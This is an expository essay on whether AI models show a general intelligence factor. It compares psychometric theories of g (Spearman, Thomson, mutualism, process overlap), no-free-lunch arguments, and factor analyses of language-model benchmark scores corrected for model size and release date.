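Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, points out that a positive manifold depends on the population as well as the tests. The strength of the general factor can vary even among people. Spearman found an average correlation between tests of 0.78 in a group with low ability and 0.47 in a group with normal ability. Psychologists still dispute the reason, and one possibility is that abler groups vary less. Since the correlation can differ this much between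 two groups of people, we can't assume that it carries over to machines.

One commenter thought a shared layout could not be the whole explanation even for people, since someone could have an excellent region for vision and a poor one for language. But all regions use the same basic design of neuron, and small differences in that design between people would affect everything a brain does. The counterpart in AI would be the amount of computing power and the efficiency of the software. This is a plausible common cause of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4, since OpenAI greatly scaled up both the models and their training data. But the extra data could also have taught GPT-4 many separate skills.

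Developers have since given language models vision, tools and forms of memory, which has closed several of the gaps described in the reply. These additions make the models' abilities more general, but much of the progress came from work on each missing part, as in the contingent world.

### No-free-lunch theorems

Critics also make a mathematical argument that, if correct, would rule out general intelligence. In his 2017 essay, Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem as proof that general intelligence does not exist. Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem against definitions of AGI that cover every possible task.

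The theorem comes in several forms. In the one that concerns learning from examples, a learner sees the correct labels for some cases and has to guess the labels of the rest. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible way of labelling the cases. On average, every learner then does equally well on the unseen cases. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove that if there are n possible labels, the expected share of wrong answers is

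(n − 1)/n.

That is 50 percent for two labels and 90 percent for ten, the same as for random guessing.

Suppose the sky has been blue every day so far, and a learner must predict its colour tomorrow. In problem A it will be blue again, and in problem B it will be green.

| Learner | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects the pattern to continue | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Expects the pattern to break | 0% | 100% | 50% |
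| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The evidence so far is the same in both problems, so the learner cannot tell them apart. The same reasoning applies to any number of unseen cases. With two labels, every problem has a twin with the same training examples and the opposite answer in every other case. A learner that gets 90 percent of the unseen cases right in one problem gets 10 percent right in its twin. All possible problems fall into such pairs, so a learner's average accuracy on unseen cases across all of them is always 50 percent.

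The result depends on giving A and B equal weight. Someone who did so would think a green sky as likely as a blue one after a thousand years of blue skies, and would learn nothing from experience. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains that almost all the problems in the average are random noise, from which nobody could learn anything. Data with a pattern can be compressed, meaning that a program shorter than the data can reproduce them, but very few possible datasets have this property. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all strings of a given length can be shortened by k bits or more, which for 20 bits is about one in 500,000.

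In real data, by contrast, labels tend to follow patterns. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, which let them reject with extremely high confidence the hypothesis that the labels were random. They also turned tables of data about airline delays and clicks into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned to predict well, although the tables had no spatial structure. GPT-3 assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complex ones, and so did untrained language models with random parameters. One kind of learner can suit many subjects because the subjects share a tendency towards simple patterns.

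Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet shows with coin flips how one learner can be more general than another:

- A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 73 percent is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and cannot adapt to any other.
- Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, so 5/6 after four heads in a row. It can learn any fixed bias.
- A person can also recognise a repeating pattern such as HTTHTTHTT, where Laplace's rule would stay at about 1/3 for heads.
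- Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every program that could have produced the data and favours short ones, would learn any pattern that a short enough program can generate. No real computer can run it.

Each of these does well in a wider range of worlds than the one before, as long as those worlds contain patterns. The extra generality also does little harm in worlds without patterns. With a fair coin, for example, Laplace's rule soon gives heads a probability near 50 percent.

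The coin example also shows when specialists still have an advantage. Someone who knows from the start that the coin lands heads 73 percent of the time will predict the first few flips better than Laplace's rule, but after a couple of hundred flips the difference is negligible. Built-in knowledge is most valuable when data are scarce. It can also save computing power, which matters in practice.

A preference for simple patterns does not guarantee success. Lattimore and Hutter prove that some learner can beat random guessing when simpler problems get more weight, but they call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny. They also show how unrepresentative examples can mislead a learner that prefers simplicity. For example, a learner might have to label the sixteen four-digit binary strings from 0000 to 1111, where the correct label is the first digit. If it is shown only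 the first eight strings, every label it sees is 0. The simplest rule is then that the label is always 0, which is wrong for all eight remaining strings. A random selection of examples would probably have revealed the real rule.

Neither the theorem nor the answer to it therefore settles whether the strong version is true. Regularities in the world make a general learner possible, but that learner could still be a collection of specialists. Goldblum and colleagues count a program as a single learner even if it holds many learning algorithms and picks whichever does best on held-out data.

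### Ranking minds on one line

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to the common view that AI advances along a single scale, from narrow systems to human level and then to superintelligence. Besides the problem of choosing weights, they argue that "human level" is a poor marker. People stopped treating chess as a sign of high intelligence once computers mastered it. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at spelling. And people would fail at almost everything in the deep sea, just as a language model would fail on an unpowered server in the desert.

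Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", combining superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. An image classifier might confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. But people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that they lack general intelligence. They conclude that one bizarre failure does not show that a system is unintelligent, nor does a high score on an IQ test show that it has broad abilities.

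Their case against a single scale depends on different abilities being only weakly correlated. As evidence, they cite the specialised skills of animals and the psychologist Howard Gardner's argument that people have several distinct kinds of intelligence. Weak correlations are doubtful in people, given the positive manifold, but more plausible across different species and machines, which don't share one design. Alexander's examples in Astral Codex Ten point the other way. Chimpanzees outperform cows across many tasks, and cows outperform frogs. But he accepts exceptions, such as bird navigation, and neither side gives a correlation across species that would settle the question.

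The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Alexander says there may be no answer to whether Einstein or Beethoven was smarter, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any measure. Both sides therefore allow that some minds can be compared and others can't, whereas a single scale would rank every pair.

The strong version does not need such a scale, since it allows two models with the same general capacity to differ in their special training. Strange profiles are therefore compatible with the transfer claim, but they are a problem for the weak version if the systems being compared are very different.

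### Whether generalists must be formidable

In 2014 the AI risk researcher Stuart Armstrong raised a different doubt in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. Even if general intelligence is possible, a generalist may be much weaker than a specialist that took the same effort to build. AI researchers had hoped for general intelligence since 1956, but the systems that had beaten people at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* were narrow.

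Armstrong imagined AI systems with separate scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and defined a system's power as the product of the three. This favours balance, because one very low score drags down the whole product. He then supposed that three designs cost the same to build:

| Scores | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

The specialist wins despite its two weak scores. Combining specialists might not help either. Armstrong supposed that joining (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) in one system could yield only (21, 21, 5), because the parts would interfere with each other. The combined system's power would be 2,205, less than either specialist's.

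Wei Dai, a commenter, objected that if specialists were the better design, evolution should have produced species adapted to the niches that people fill as chemical engineers or programmers. Instead, one species learned to do all of these jobs. Armstrong replied that most animals are highly specialised, and that a little understanding and planning may help a lot while having more adds little. Dai answered that people show little sign of diminishing returns, even up to the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, and that it would be surprising if diminishing returns began just above that level.

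Armstrong's model shows that a specialist could win, but the result depends entirely on how much effort he assumed each system would take to build. If the same effort could build a system with scores of (14, 14, 14), its power would be 2,744 and the generalist would win. His historical evidence has also weakened since 2014. Goldblum and colleagues describe how neural networks of a few general designs took over tasks that once needed domain-specific methods. This is only partial evidence for generalists, because developers can train the same design separately for each task.

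Armstrong still thought general intelligence was possible and deserved the most concern. But he suggested the most dangerous AI might have only minimal general ability and an overwhelming advantage in one domain, such as manipulating people.

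## How a general factor can appear without a single capacity

A general factor appears in any set of tests that all correlate positively, whatever makes them correlate. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, point out that this is a mathematical necessity, not a discovery about the mind. Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, generated tables of random positive correlations between five imaginary tests, with no underlying causes. On average, a single factor accounted for 47 percent of the variance, about as much as g does in people. When the correlations were weaker, all between 0 and 0.5, it still accounted for 29 percent.

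Positive correlations don't even show that one dimension is enough, as the psychologist Eric Turkheimer objected in Cato Unbound (2007). Suppose two verbal tests correlate at 0.8, as do two spatial tests, and each verbal test correlates at 0.2 with each spatial test. All four tests load equally on the first component, which accounts for 55 percent of the variance. But a second component, the difference between verbal and spatial scores, accounts for another 35 percent.

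Anyone who infers the strong version from a general factor therefore has to rule out other explanations for the correlations. Psychologists have worked out three such explanations in detail.

### Thomson's sampling model

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson answered Spearman with a model that has no general capacity. In the model, the mind contains a large number of independent elements, which he called bonds. Thomson deliberately left open what the bonds were; they could be inherited traits, pieces of knowledge or habits of thought. Each test draws on a random sample of bonds, and a person's score is the sum of the bonds in that sample.

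Tredoux (2025) sets out the derivation in *A Gaggle of g's*. Suppose that each element has a variance of 1 across people, and that test i draws on a fraction p of the elements and test j on a fraction q.

1. Test i adds up pN elements. They are independent, so their variances add up too, and the variance of the score is pN. For test j it is qN.
2. An element has a probability p of being in the first sample and q of being in the second, so the two samples should have about pqN elements in common.
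3. Only the common elements make the two scores vary together, and each adds 1 to their covariance. The expected covariance is pqN.
4. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

r = pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq).

Since √(pq) is √p × √q, each correlation is the product of two numbers, one for each test. Spearman expected this same pattern from a single general factor, with √p and √q as the loadings. Finding the pattern in real scores therefore can't show which of the two was right.

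With 1,000 elements and p = q = 0.5, each test draws on 500 elements and any two tests share about 250, so their correlation is 250/500, or 0.5. With ten such tests, the first component has an eigenvalue of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 and accounts for 55 percent of the variance, which would not be unusual in human data. But the chance that a given element is in all ten samples is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, so only about one of the 1,000 elements contributes to every test, and improving it would barely change anyone's score.

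Training could still transfer between tests. If practice for one test improved all 500 of its elements equally, every other test would gain about half as much, because it shares 250 of those elements. Some transfer between tasks is therefore weak evidence for a single capacity.

Shalizi simulated a version with 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities. Any test could draw on 500 of these abilities, and each of the rest was specific to one test. In the first run, a single factor accounted for 48 percent of the variance in scores among 1,000 simulated people, and the scores passed a standard statistical test for having only one common factor. Only three abilities contributed to all 11 tests. The 48 percent figure was high, since the average over 1,000 repetitions was 29 percent.

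Shalizi did not offer this as a serious account of the mind, and its scores fit a single factor too well. Scores from real intelligence tests fail the same statistical test of fit because they also have group factors, which purely random sampling doesn't produce. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised further problems. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although a narrow test should draw on few elements. Scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the two tasks should draw on nearly the same elements.

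Tredoux objects that Thomson only cut general intelligence into "a gaggle of little gs". An element that can help with any test is already a small general ability, so the model assumes what it is supposed to replace. Thomson had replied to this complaint in 1949, saying he meant more than that g was composite. He thought the causes behind it were an "inextricable tangle". Tredoux is right that the model needs elements with many uses and doesn't explain why they exist. But whether there is one capacity or a thousand matters a great deal for the strong version, because one capacity can be raised as a whole. In Thomson's model, someone would have to improve hundreds of unrelated elements to get the same effect.

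### Abilities that help one another

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) introduces mutualism, the theory that mental abilities correlate because they help one another grow. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn make memory more efficient. The paper compares this to a lake. If some lakes were better than others in every respect, from water quality to the variety of fish, biologists would not have to assume a single hidden quantity that made a lake good. The parts of a lake affect one another, so an advantage in one can spread to the rest.

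They adapted an equation that ecologists use for interacting species:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, summed over every other ability j.

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, aᵢ is how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach without help. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. The first term describes growth that speeds up and then levels off at Kᵢ, and the second adds the help from the other abilities. Growth stops when the two terms add up to zero. Dividing by aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ then gives

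xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

Each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others. If two abilities have limits K₁ and K₂ and help each other with equal strength M, the first ends up at (K₁ + MK₂)/(1 − M²) and the second at (K₂ + MK₁)/(1 − M²). Both abilities depend on both limits, so they correlate even if the limits are independent. If the independent limits have equal variance, the correlation is 2M/(1 + M²), or 0.10 when M is 0.05.

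In their main simulation, van der Maas and colleagues gave 1,000 imaginary people 16 abilities with independent limits and set every M to 0.05. The correlations between abilities were close to 0.5, because each ability had 15 others helping it, and a single factor fitted the scores well. The high scorers shared no particular advantage. One might have had an exceptionally high limit for memory and another for language.

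Mutualism, unlike Thomson's model, can also produce group factors. When van der Maas and colleagues made the links stronger within four groups of abilities (0.08) than between them (0.02), they got four group factors with a general factor above them. The general factor still appeared when a few links were negative, so that some abilities held others back.

A weakness is that the result depends heavily on the strength of the links, M, and van der Maas and colleagues describe the value they use as arbitrary. With 16 equally linked abilities, their formula gives correlations of 0.14 when M is 0.03, 0.51 when it is 0.05 and 0.99 when it is 0.065. If M is slightly higher than 0.065, the abilities grow without limit.

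In this model the single-cause claim is false, but something close to the transfer claim is true. Raising the limit of one of the 16 abilities by 1 point would eventually raise that ability by 1.14 points and each of the others by 0.19. The other 15 would gain 2.86 points in total, so most of the improvement would be in abilities that nobody had worked on.

### Process overlap theory

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is a sampling model like Thomson's, but it specifies which kinds of process the tests sample. Some processes are specific to a domain, such as handling words or picturing shapes. Others are executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and holding back an obvious but wrong answer. Many kinds of question need executive processes, so all tests correlate, even though no single process is necessary for every question. Tests in the same domain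 also share domain-specific processes, so they correlate more strongly with each other and form group factors.

The theory also differs from Thomson's in how the processes combine. Each question has a part for every domain it involves, and a person must pass all the parts to get it right. The probability of a correct answer is the product, over the domains, of

1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = Σ a(θ − b).

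The sum covers the processes that the question needs in that domain. θ is the person's level on a process, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates stronger people from weaker ones. A strong process can make up for a weak one in the same domain, because the model adds them together, but not for one in another domain, because the model multiplies the domains' probabilities. Someone with a 50 percent chance of passing the executive part of a question and a 90 percent chance of passing the verbal part has a 45 percent chance of answering correctly. Perfect verbal skill would raise this only to 50 percent, whereas raising the executive part to 90 percent would raise it to 81 percent.

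Executive processes therefore limit performance on many tasks at once, which brings process overlap theory close to the g theory it opposes. The reply *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies* (2016) treats it as support for g theory. The two theories still differ on whether there are several executive processes that can vary separately or only one. Process overlap theory can't yet settle this, because its proponents have not decided what the processes are. Conway, Kovacs and others concede in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* that the original version treated the executive system as a "black box".

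### Evidence from people

Better statistics on the same test scores won't distinguish between these theories. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, conclude that Thomson's model and a general factor are statistically indistinguishable, even though they describe the brain very differently. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a page of Shalizi's research notes, suggests looking at the geometry of the scores instead of their correlations, but only as an idea to try. Psychologists have mostly turned to other kinds of evidence.

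Kovacs and Conway rely most on evidence from brain damage. An injury in one place can ruin spatial ability and leave verbal ability intact, while an injury elsewhere can do the opposite. They argue that neither injury could be so selective if people used one general ability for both. Defenders of g reply that the injuries affect only specific abilities lower in the hierarchy. Jensen and Eysenck had even cited selective injuries as evidence against Thomson's theory, since damage to a pool of widely shared elements should impair every ability. Selective injuries are therefore a problem for both g and Thomson's theory, and they fit process overlap theory better because it includes domain-specific processes.

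A second argument concerns the Flynn effect, the long rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century. Scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract patterns, rose by as much as 15 points in a generation, whereas scores on vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose only 2 or 3 points in half a century. A rise in a single capacity should have raised all of these scores. Some g theorists answer that the Flynn effect has nothing to do with g. But the matrices are among the tests with the highest loadings on g, so if these theorists are right, scores on such a test can rise a long way without any change in g.

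These arguments count mainly against an ability that people use on every task. Jensen thought g instead reflected a property that affects all mental processes, such as their speed. An injury could destroy one process while leaving the speed of the rest unchanged. Researchers have found properties related to g, but none accounts for much of it. Kovacs and Conway report that the condition of the brain's white matter, the wiring between regions, accounts for about 10 percent of the differences in g. Tredoux gives a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and intelligence in adults, which corresponds to about 16 percent of the differences in intelligence.

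The heritability of the general factor does not by itself establish that a single capacity underlies it. Shalizi shows that if Thomson's independent abilities are each partly inherited, the general factor will also appear to be inherited. The same is true in the mutualism model. But tests with higher loadings on g also tend to be more heritable, and van der Maas and colleagues could reproduce this pattern only by adding weak correlations between the genetic influences on different abilities, which reintroduces a small common cause.

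Following people over time is a better way to test mutualism. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017), Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 on vocabulary and matrix puzzles, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. People who started with a higher score on either test improved more on the other. A mutualism model fitted the data much better than a model with one general factor or one in which only reasoning helps vocabulary.

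The effects were small. Initial vocabulary accounted for about 4 percent of the differences in puzzle gains, and initial puzzle scores for about 2 percent of the differences in vocabulary gains. The study was also a limited trial of g theory because it used only two tests on two occasions. Nobody manipulated either ability, so a third influence, such as better schooling for pupils who seem clever, could have produced the same pattern. Kievit and colleagues think a general factor and mutualism most likely operate together, with early differences growing as abilities reinforce one another. They also cite studies whose results fit g theory better than mutualism.

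Process overlap theory has mixed support. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023) reports that people did worse on matrix puzzles when a second task occupied their executive control, but not when it only filled their short-term memory for words or images. The theory predicts this, but a single executive capacity would also explain it. In *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021) reanalysed tests of several supposed executive processes and found that general processing speed was moderately related to reasoning, which is closer to Jensen's idea.

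The matter is not settled, but the evidence counts fairly strongly against one ability that people use for everything. It is consistent with a common influence on many separate processes, probably alongside some mutual help among them. Some of the disagreement arises because people are addressing different claims. *g, a statistical myth*, a LessWrong discussion of Shalizi's essay, covers a rebuttal by the critic Dalliard, who argued that the evidence for g goes well beyond correlations. One commenter noticed that Shalizi was denying that the correlations reveal a single cause, while Dalliard was defending the use of one scale whatever the causes were. Both could be right, since Shalizi was objecting to the strong version and Dalliard was defending the weak one.

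### A general factor from developers' budgets

AI models could show a general factor for a simpler reason, which is that some developers put more work into everything, as in Epoch AI's contingent world of unrelated skills. A small example, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how strong the resulting factor can be. Suppose that

score = developer effort + skill-specific luck.

Effort has a variance of 2 across developers, and each developer puts the same effort into every skill. Luck has a variance of 1 and is independent across skills. The variance of each score is then 2 + 1 = 3. Two scores of the same model have only effort in common, so their covariance is 2 and their correlation is 2/3.

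With ten benchmarks, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 9 × 2/3 = 7, so the first component accounts for 70 percent of the variance and each of the other nine accounts for 3.3 percent. The total score on nine benchmarks accounts for 63 percent of the variance in the tenth. The weak version is therefore true, and the general factor is stronger than the one psychologists usually find in people. The strong version is false, because work on one skill does not improve the others.

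The arithmetic would be the same if the shared term were a general capacity inside each model instead of developer effort. Comparing only developers with similar budgets would not distinguish the two explanations. If the variance of effort fell from 2 to 0.25, the correlations would fall to 0.2 and the first component's share of the variance to 28 percent. But a general capacity that developers could buy with a larger budget would also vary less among their models, with the same result.

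Real developers have different priorities, and adding this to the example produces a second component. Suppose five of the benchmarks test programming and five test mathematics, and that 1.5 of the 2 units of effort variance is common to all ten, while the other 0.5 is separate for each subject. Benchmarks in the same subject still correlate at 2/3, but those in different subjects correlate at only 0.5. The first component's share of the variance falls to 62 percent, and a second component, with 12 percent, separates programming from mathematics. Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component could have arisen this way, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents. It could also have arisen if models had a general capacity and developers added some specialised training.

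### What else could make AI scores correlate

Several other things could make models' scores rise and fall together, and some would fit the strong version better than others. Newer models tend to be larger and trained on more data with better methods, so release date mostly stands in for these causes and is not a separate one.

A defender of the strong version could accept model size more easily than any other cause. Size is a property of the system itself, and a larger network may be better at learning whatever its training data contain. Size would then resemble Jensen's idea of a property that affects every mental process. The defender would still have to show that larger models learn better in general and don't just have room for more separate skills. Size also couldn't be the only cause if a positive manifold appeared among models of the same size.

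Common training methods could also produce a general factor, though methods that every model shares, such as the transformer, could not. Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through a problem in steps might improve mathematics, science and programming together. If the model learns one way of reasoning and applies it everywhere, a defender of the hypothesis could reasonably call that a general capacity. If developers have to repeat the training for each subject, the models have learned separate skills by the same method.

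Krakauer compares the dispute over language models to the one between Spearman and Thomson. Overlapping training data fit Thomson's model better. Thomson's elements could be millions of facts and techniques in the text, with each benchmark drawing on some of them. Models that had learned more of these elements would do better on most benchmarks without having any single capacity. A defender of the hypothesis could not accept the data themselves as the single cause, but could argue that a model learns a more general skill from them, such as how to follow an argument. That skill would then be the cause, and it should also help with subjects that the data did not cover.

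Tuning to known benchmarks is the one cause a defender would have to reject. If one developer prepares its models for all the popular benchmarks and a rival prepares for none, the first developer's models will score higher on all of them, even if preparing for one benchmark doesn't help with the others. This is like the budget example, except that the effort goes directly into the tests. If tuning is the main cause, scores on the popular benchmarks should be poor predictors of results on new ones that developers could not prepare for.

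## Evidence that one factor dominates language-model scores

Several research groups have run Spearman's kind of analysis on large tables of language-model scores. One factor usually accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the variance, more than g usually does in people. But most of the tables mix old and new models of very different sizes, which would produce a strong factor even if abilities had little else in common. When researchers adjust for size or release date, the factor gets weaker but does not disappear.

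### The figures before any correction

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analyzes scores from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates from the 3,862 models listed in March 2024, then compared the scores of the remaining 591 on 12 tests of common sense, mathematics, reading and factual knowledge. All 66 correlations between tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in tests of people. The general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance. They had expected four group factors like those in people, but found only one, which combined reading and knowledge.

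Some of the difference between models and people comes from the tests. Random error lowers correlations, and these tests had little of it, because models don't get tired and half of the tests had 300 questions or more. On the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also less varied than a good IQ battery. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, and none measured spatial ability, memory or speed. The three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so they were almost the same test.

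Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it was intelligence or achievement, because nobody can be sure which problems are new to a model trained on much of the internet. They cite the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who objected in 2011 that IBM had designed its *Jeopardy!* champion, Watson, for that one quiz. Detterman proposed giving computers new IQ tests written by experts, without letting the developers add data or algorithms afterwards. Language models come closer to meeting that condition than Watson did, since developers are not supposed to train on the benchmarks, but the models still generalise unreliably.

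Later analyses gave similar figures. Epoch AI used rank correlations to measure how similarly pairs of benchmarks order the same models. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. Rankings were therefore nearly as similar across categories as within them. Some of these correlations are very imprecise because Epoch AI included pairs with as few as five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 percent of the time.

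In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers under the same conditions. Using a form of factor analysis, they found that one factor explained 75 percent of the total variance and that every benchmark's loading on it was above 0.76. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the first component explained almost 70 percent of the variance in another dataset. Parallel analysis allowed up to three components in that dataset, so a dominant factor need not be the only one.

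### Why mixing old and new models inflates them

Epoch AI uses two of its benchmarks to illustrate how correlations tend to be higher when the models tested span a wider range of release dates. METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, which are close enough in ability that some of them may rank differently on different benchmarks.

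A simple formula shows the size of the effect. Suppose that release date accounts for a share d of the variance in each of two benchmarks, and that the rest of the scores, after removing the part predicted by date, correlate at r₀. The correlation in the mixed sample is then

r = d + (1 − d)r₀.

Suppose release date accounts for half of the variance in scores on each benchmark. If the remaining variance correlates at 0.4 between benchmarks, the scores correlate at 0.7 in a sample that mixes release dates. If the remaining variance does not correlate at all, the scores still correlate at 0.5. With 12 benchmarks, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair produces a first component that explains 54 percent of the variance, even though among models released on the same day, a model's score on one benchmark would not help predict its score on any other.

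On Krakauer's five core benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90 percent of the variance among 19 models. The formula also gives a rough check on whether release date explains this result. If date accounted for 60 percent of the variance in each benchmark, about the middle of the actual range, date alone would produce a first component with about 68 percent of the variance. The models' scores must therefore also have a good deal in common that a simple trend over time does not explain.

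Release date is a proxy for better methods, more data and larger size, so adjusting for it removes correlation due to real progress as well as coincidence. The adjusted correlation is therefore appropriate for choosing between models released at about the same time, and the unadjusted one for comparing a 2023 model with a 2026 one.

*Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) divides 265 models that handle both images and text into three groups by release period. In each group, five components accounted for 86 to 89 percent of the variance in scores on 13 or 14 benchmarks. If the benchmarks were unrelated, five components would account for less than 40 percent. But reaching 95 percent took eight or nine components, so models from the same period still differed in many smaller ways.

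Near-copies of the same model cause a different problem, because counting each one separately gives the largest model families too much influence. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard, many of them retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Near-copies probably did not create the general factor in the Ilić and Gignac study, because its results were similar in samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, with more near-copies removed each time.

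### Removing the effect of model size

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Ilić and Gignac found that size correlated at 0.54 with scores on their general factor. Most of the gain in scores came below about 10 billion parameters.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested how much of the general factor model size explains, using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard. These are difficult reasoning tasks, such as spotting sarcasm, tracking swapped objects and working out who is lying. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve to scores against model size, then analysed the differences between actual and predicted scores. After this adjustment, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negative. The first eigenvalue fell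 from 11.70 to 9.34 out of 19, or from 62 to 49 percent of the variance.

Parameter count therefore explains part of the positive manifold, but most of it remains after accounting for size. Other differences between models of the same size could explain the rest, including the amount and quality of their training data. All 19 tasks were also multiple-choice, so some models may have done better on all of them just by handling that format well.

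Kearns then proposed a "structured capabilities model", which combines factor analysis with scaling laws, the formulas that predict performance from size. It works in three steps:

1. Each score s becomes log[(s − c)/(1 − s)], apart from some constants, where c is the score expected from guessing. This undoes the S-shaped curve. On a task with four options, going from 85 to 95 percent counts for more than twice as much as going from 50 to 60 percent.
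2. Each capability of an AI model equals a weight times the logarithm of its size, plus a remainder for whatever size does not explain.
3. Each transformed score is a weighted sum of the capabilities, plus an error specific to that task.

An ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores produced one dominant factor that explained 72 percent of the common variance. In the structured capabilities model, the three largest factors explained 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor was an illusion created by model size.

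Another result in the thesis undercuts this conclusion. When Kearns transformed the scores but left size out of the model, the three largest factors had 41, 37 and 14 percent, almost exactly the same as with size included. The transformation had therefore split up the dominant factor, and adding size made hardly any difference. All three factors also still rose with size. And because the model lets its factors correlate, a general factor could persist in those correlations even when no single factor dominates.

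Kearns also tested whether the structured capabilities model predicts scores better. For each task, Kearns estimated the language models' capabilities from the other 18 tasks, learned how these related to scores on the hidden task in the lowest-scoring 80 percent of language models, and predicted the scores of the top 20 percent. The average squared error on the transformed scale was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The structured capabilities model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70 percent of its average advantage came from one task, reconstructing a person's schedule.

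The comparison with size is more informative because a model's scores on other tasks predicted its score on a hidden task much better than its parameter count did. Those scores therefore contain information about the model that its size does not. This supports part of the prediction claim, but Kearns used five numbers per model to make the predictions, and the claim requires using only one.

Hardy and colleagues also found that model size was linked to about 40 percent of the variation in scores. The relation between size and their general factor was very consistent across different kinds of model, with a reliability of 0.97 out of 1, compared with 0.53 for size and ordinary benchmark scores.

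### Removing the effect of release date

Leading companies rarely publish the size of their models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, adjusted for release date instead. Zhu used Artificial Analysis's leaderboard from 6 July 2026, which covered 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as how long it reasons before answering. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

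Four of the benchmarks approximate paid work. In GDPval, judges compare models' work on professional tasks. Terminal-Bench tests whether a model can complete tasks on a computer by typing commands, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test whether it can handle customers' requests using software tools. The other eight cover science, programming, general knowledge, long documents and following instructions. Zhu wanted to know whether the four economic benchmarks measured anything the other eight did not, and set the hypotheses and pass marks before looking at the data.

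Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The first component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variance. Its eigenvalue was 9.53, compared with 1.79 at the 95th percentile of random data. The second eigenvalue, 0.91, was below the corresponding random-data threshold of 1.57, so parallel analysis kept one factor.

A one-factor model would assign all the common variance to that factor, so Zhu extracted three factors to measure how dominant the first was. The squared loadings on the three factors summed to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, so the first accounted for 74.5 percent of the common variance (7.79/10.45). This is not comparable with the nearly equal 75 percent that Haznitrama and colleagues found, because theirs is a share of total variance.

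Release date explained about half of the variance in the first factor. Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and repeated the analysis on the differences from the line. The first factor's share of the variance fell by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6 percent.

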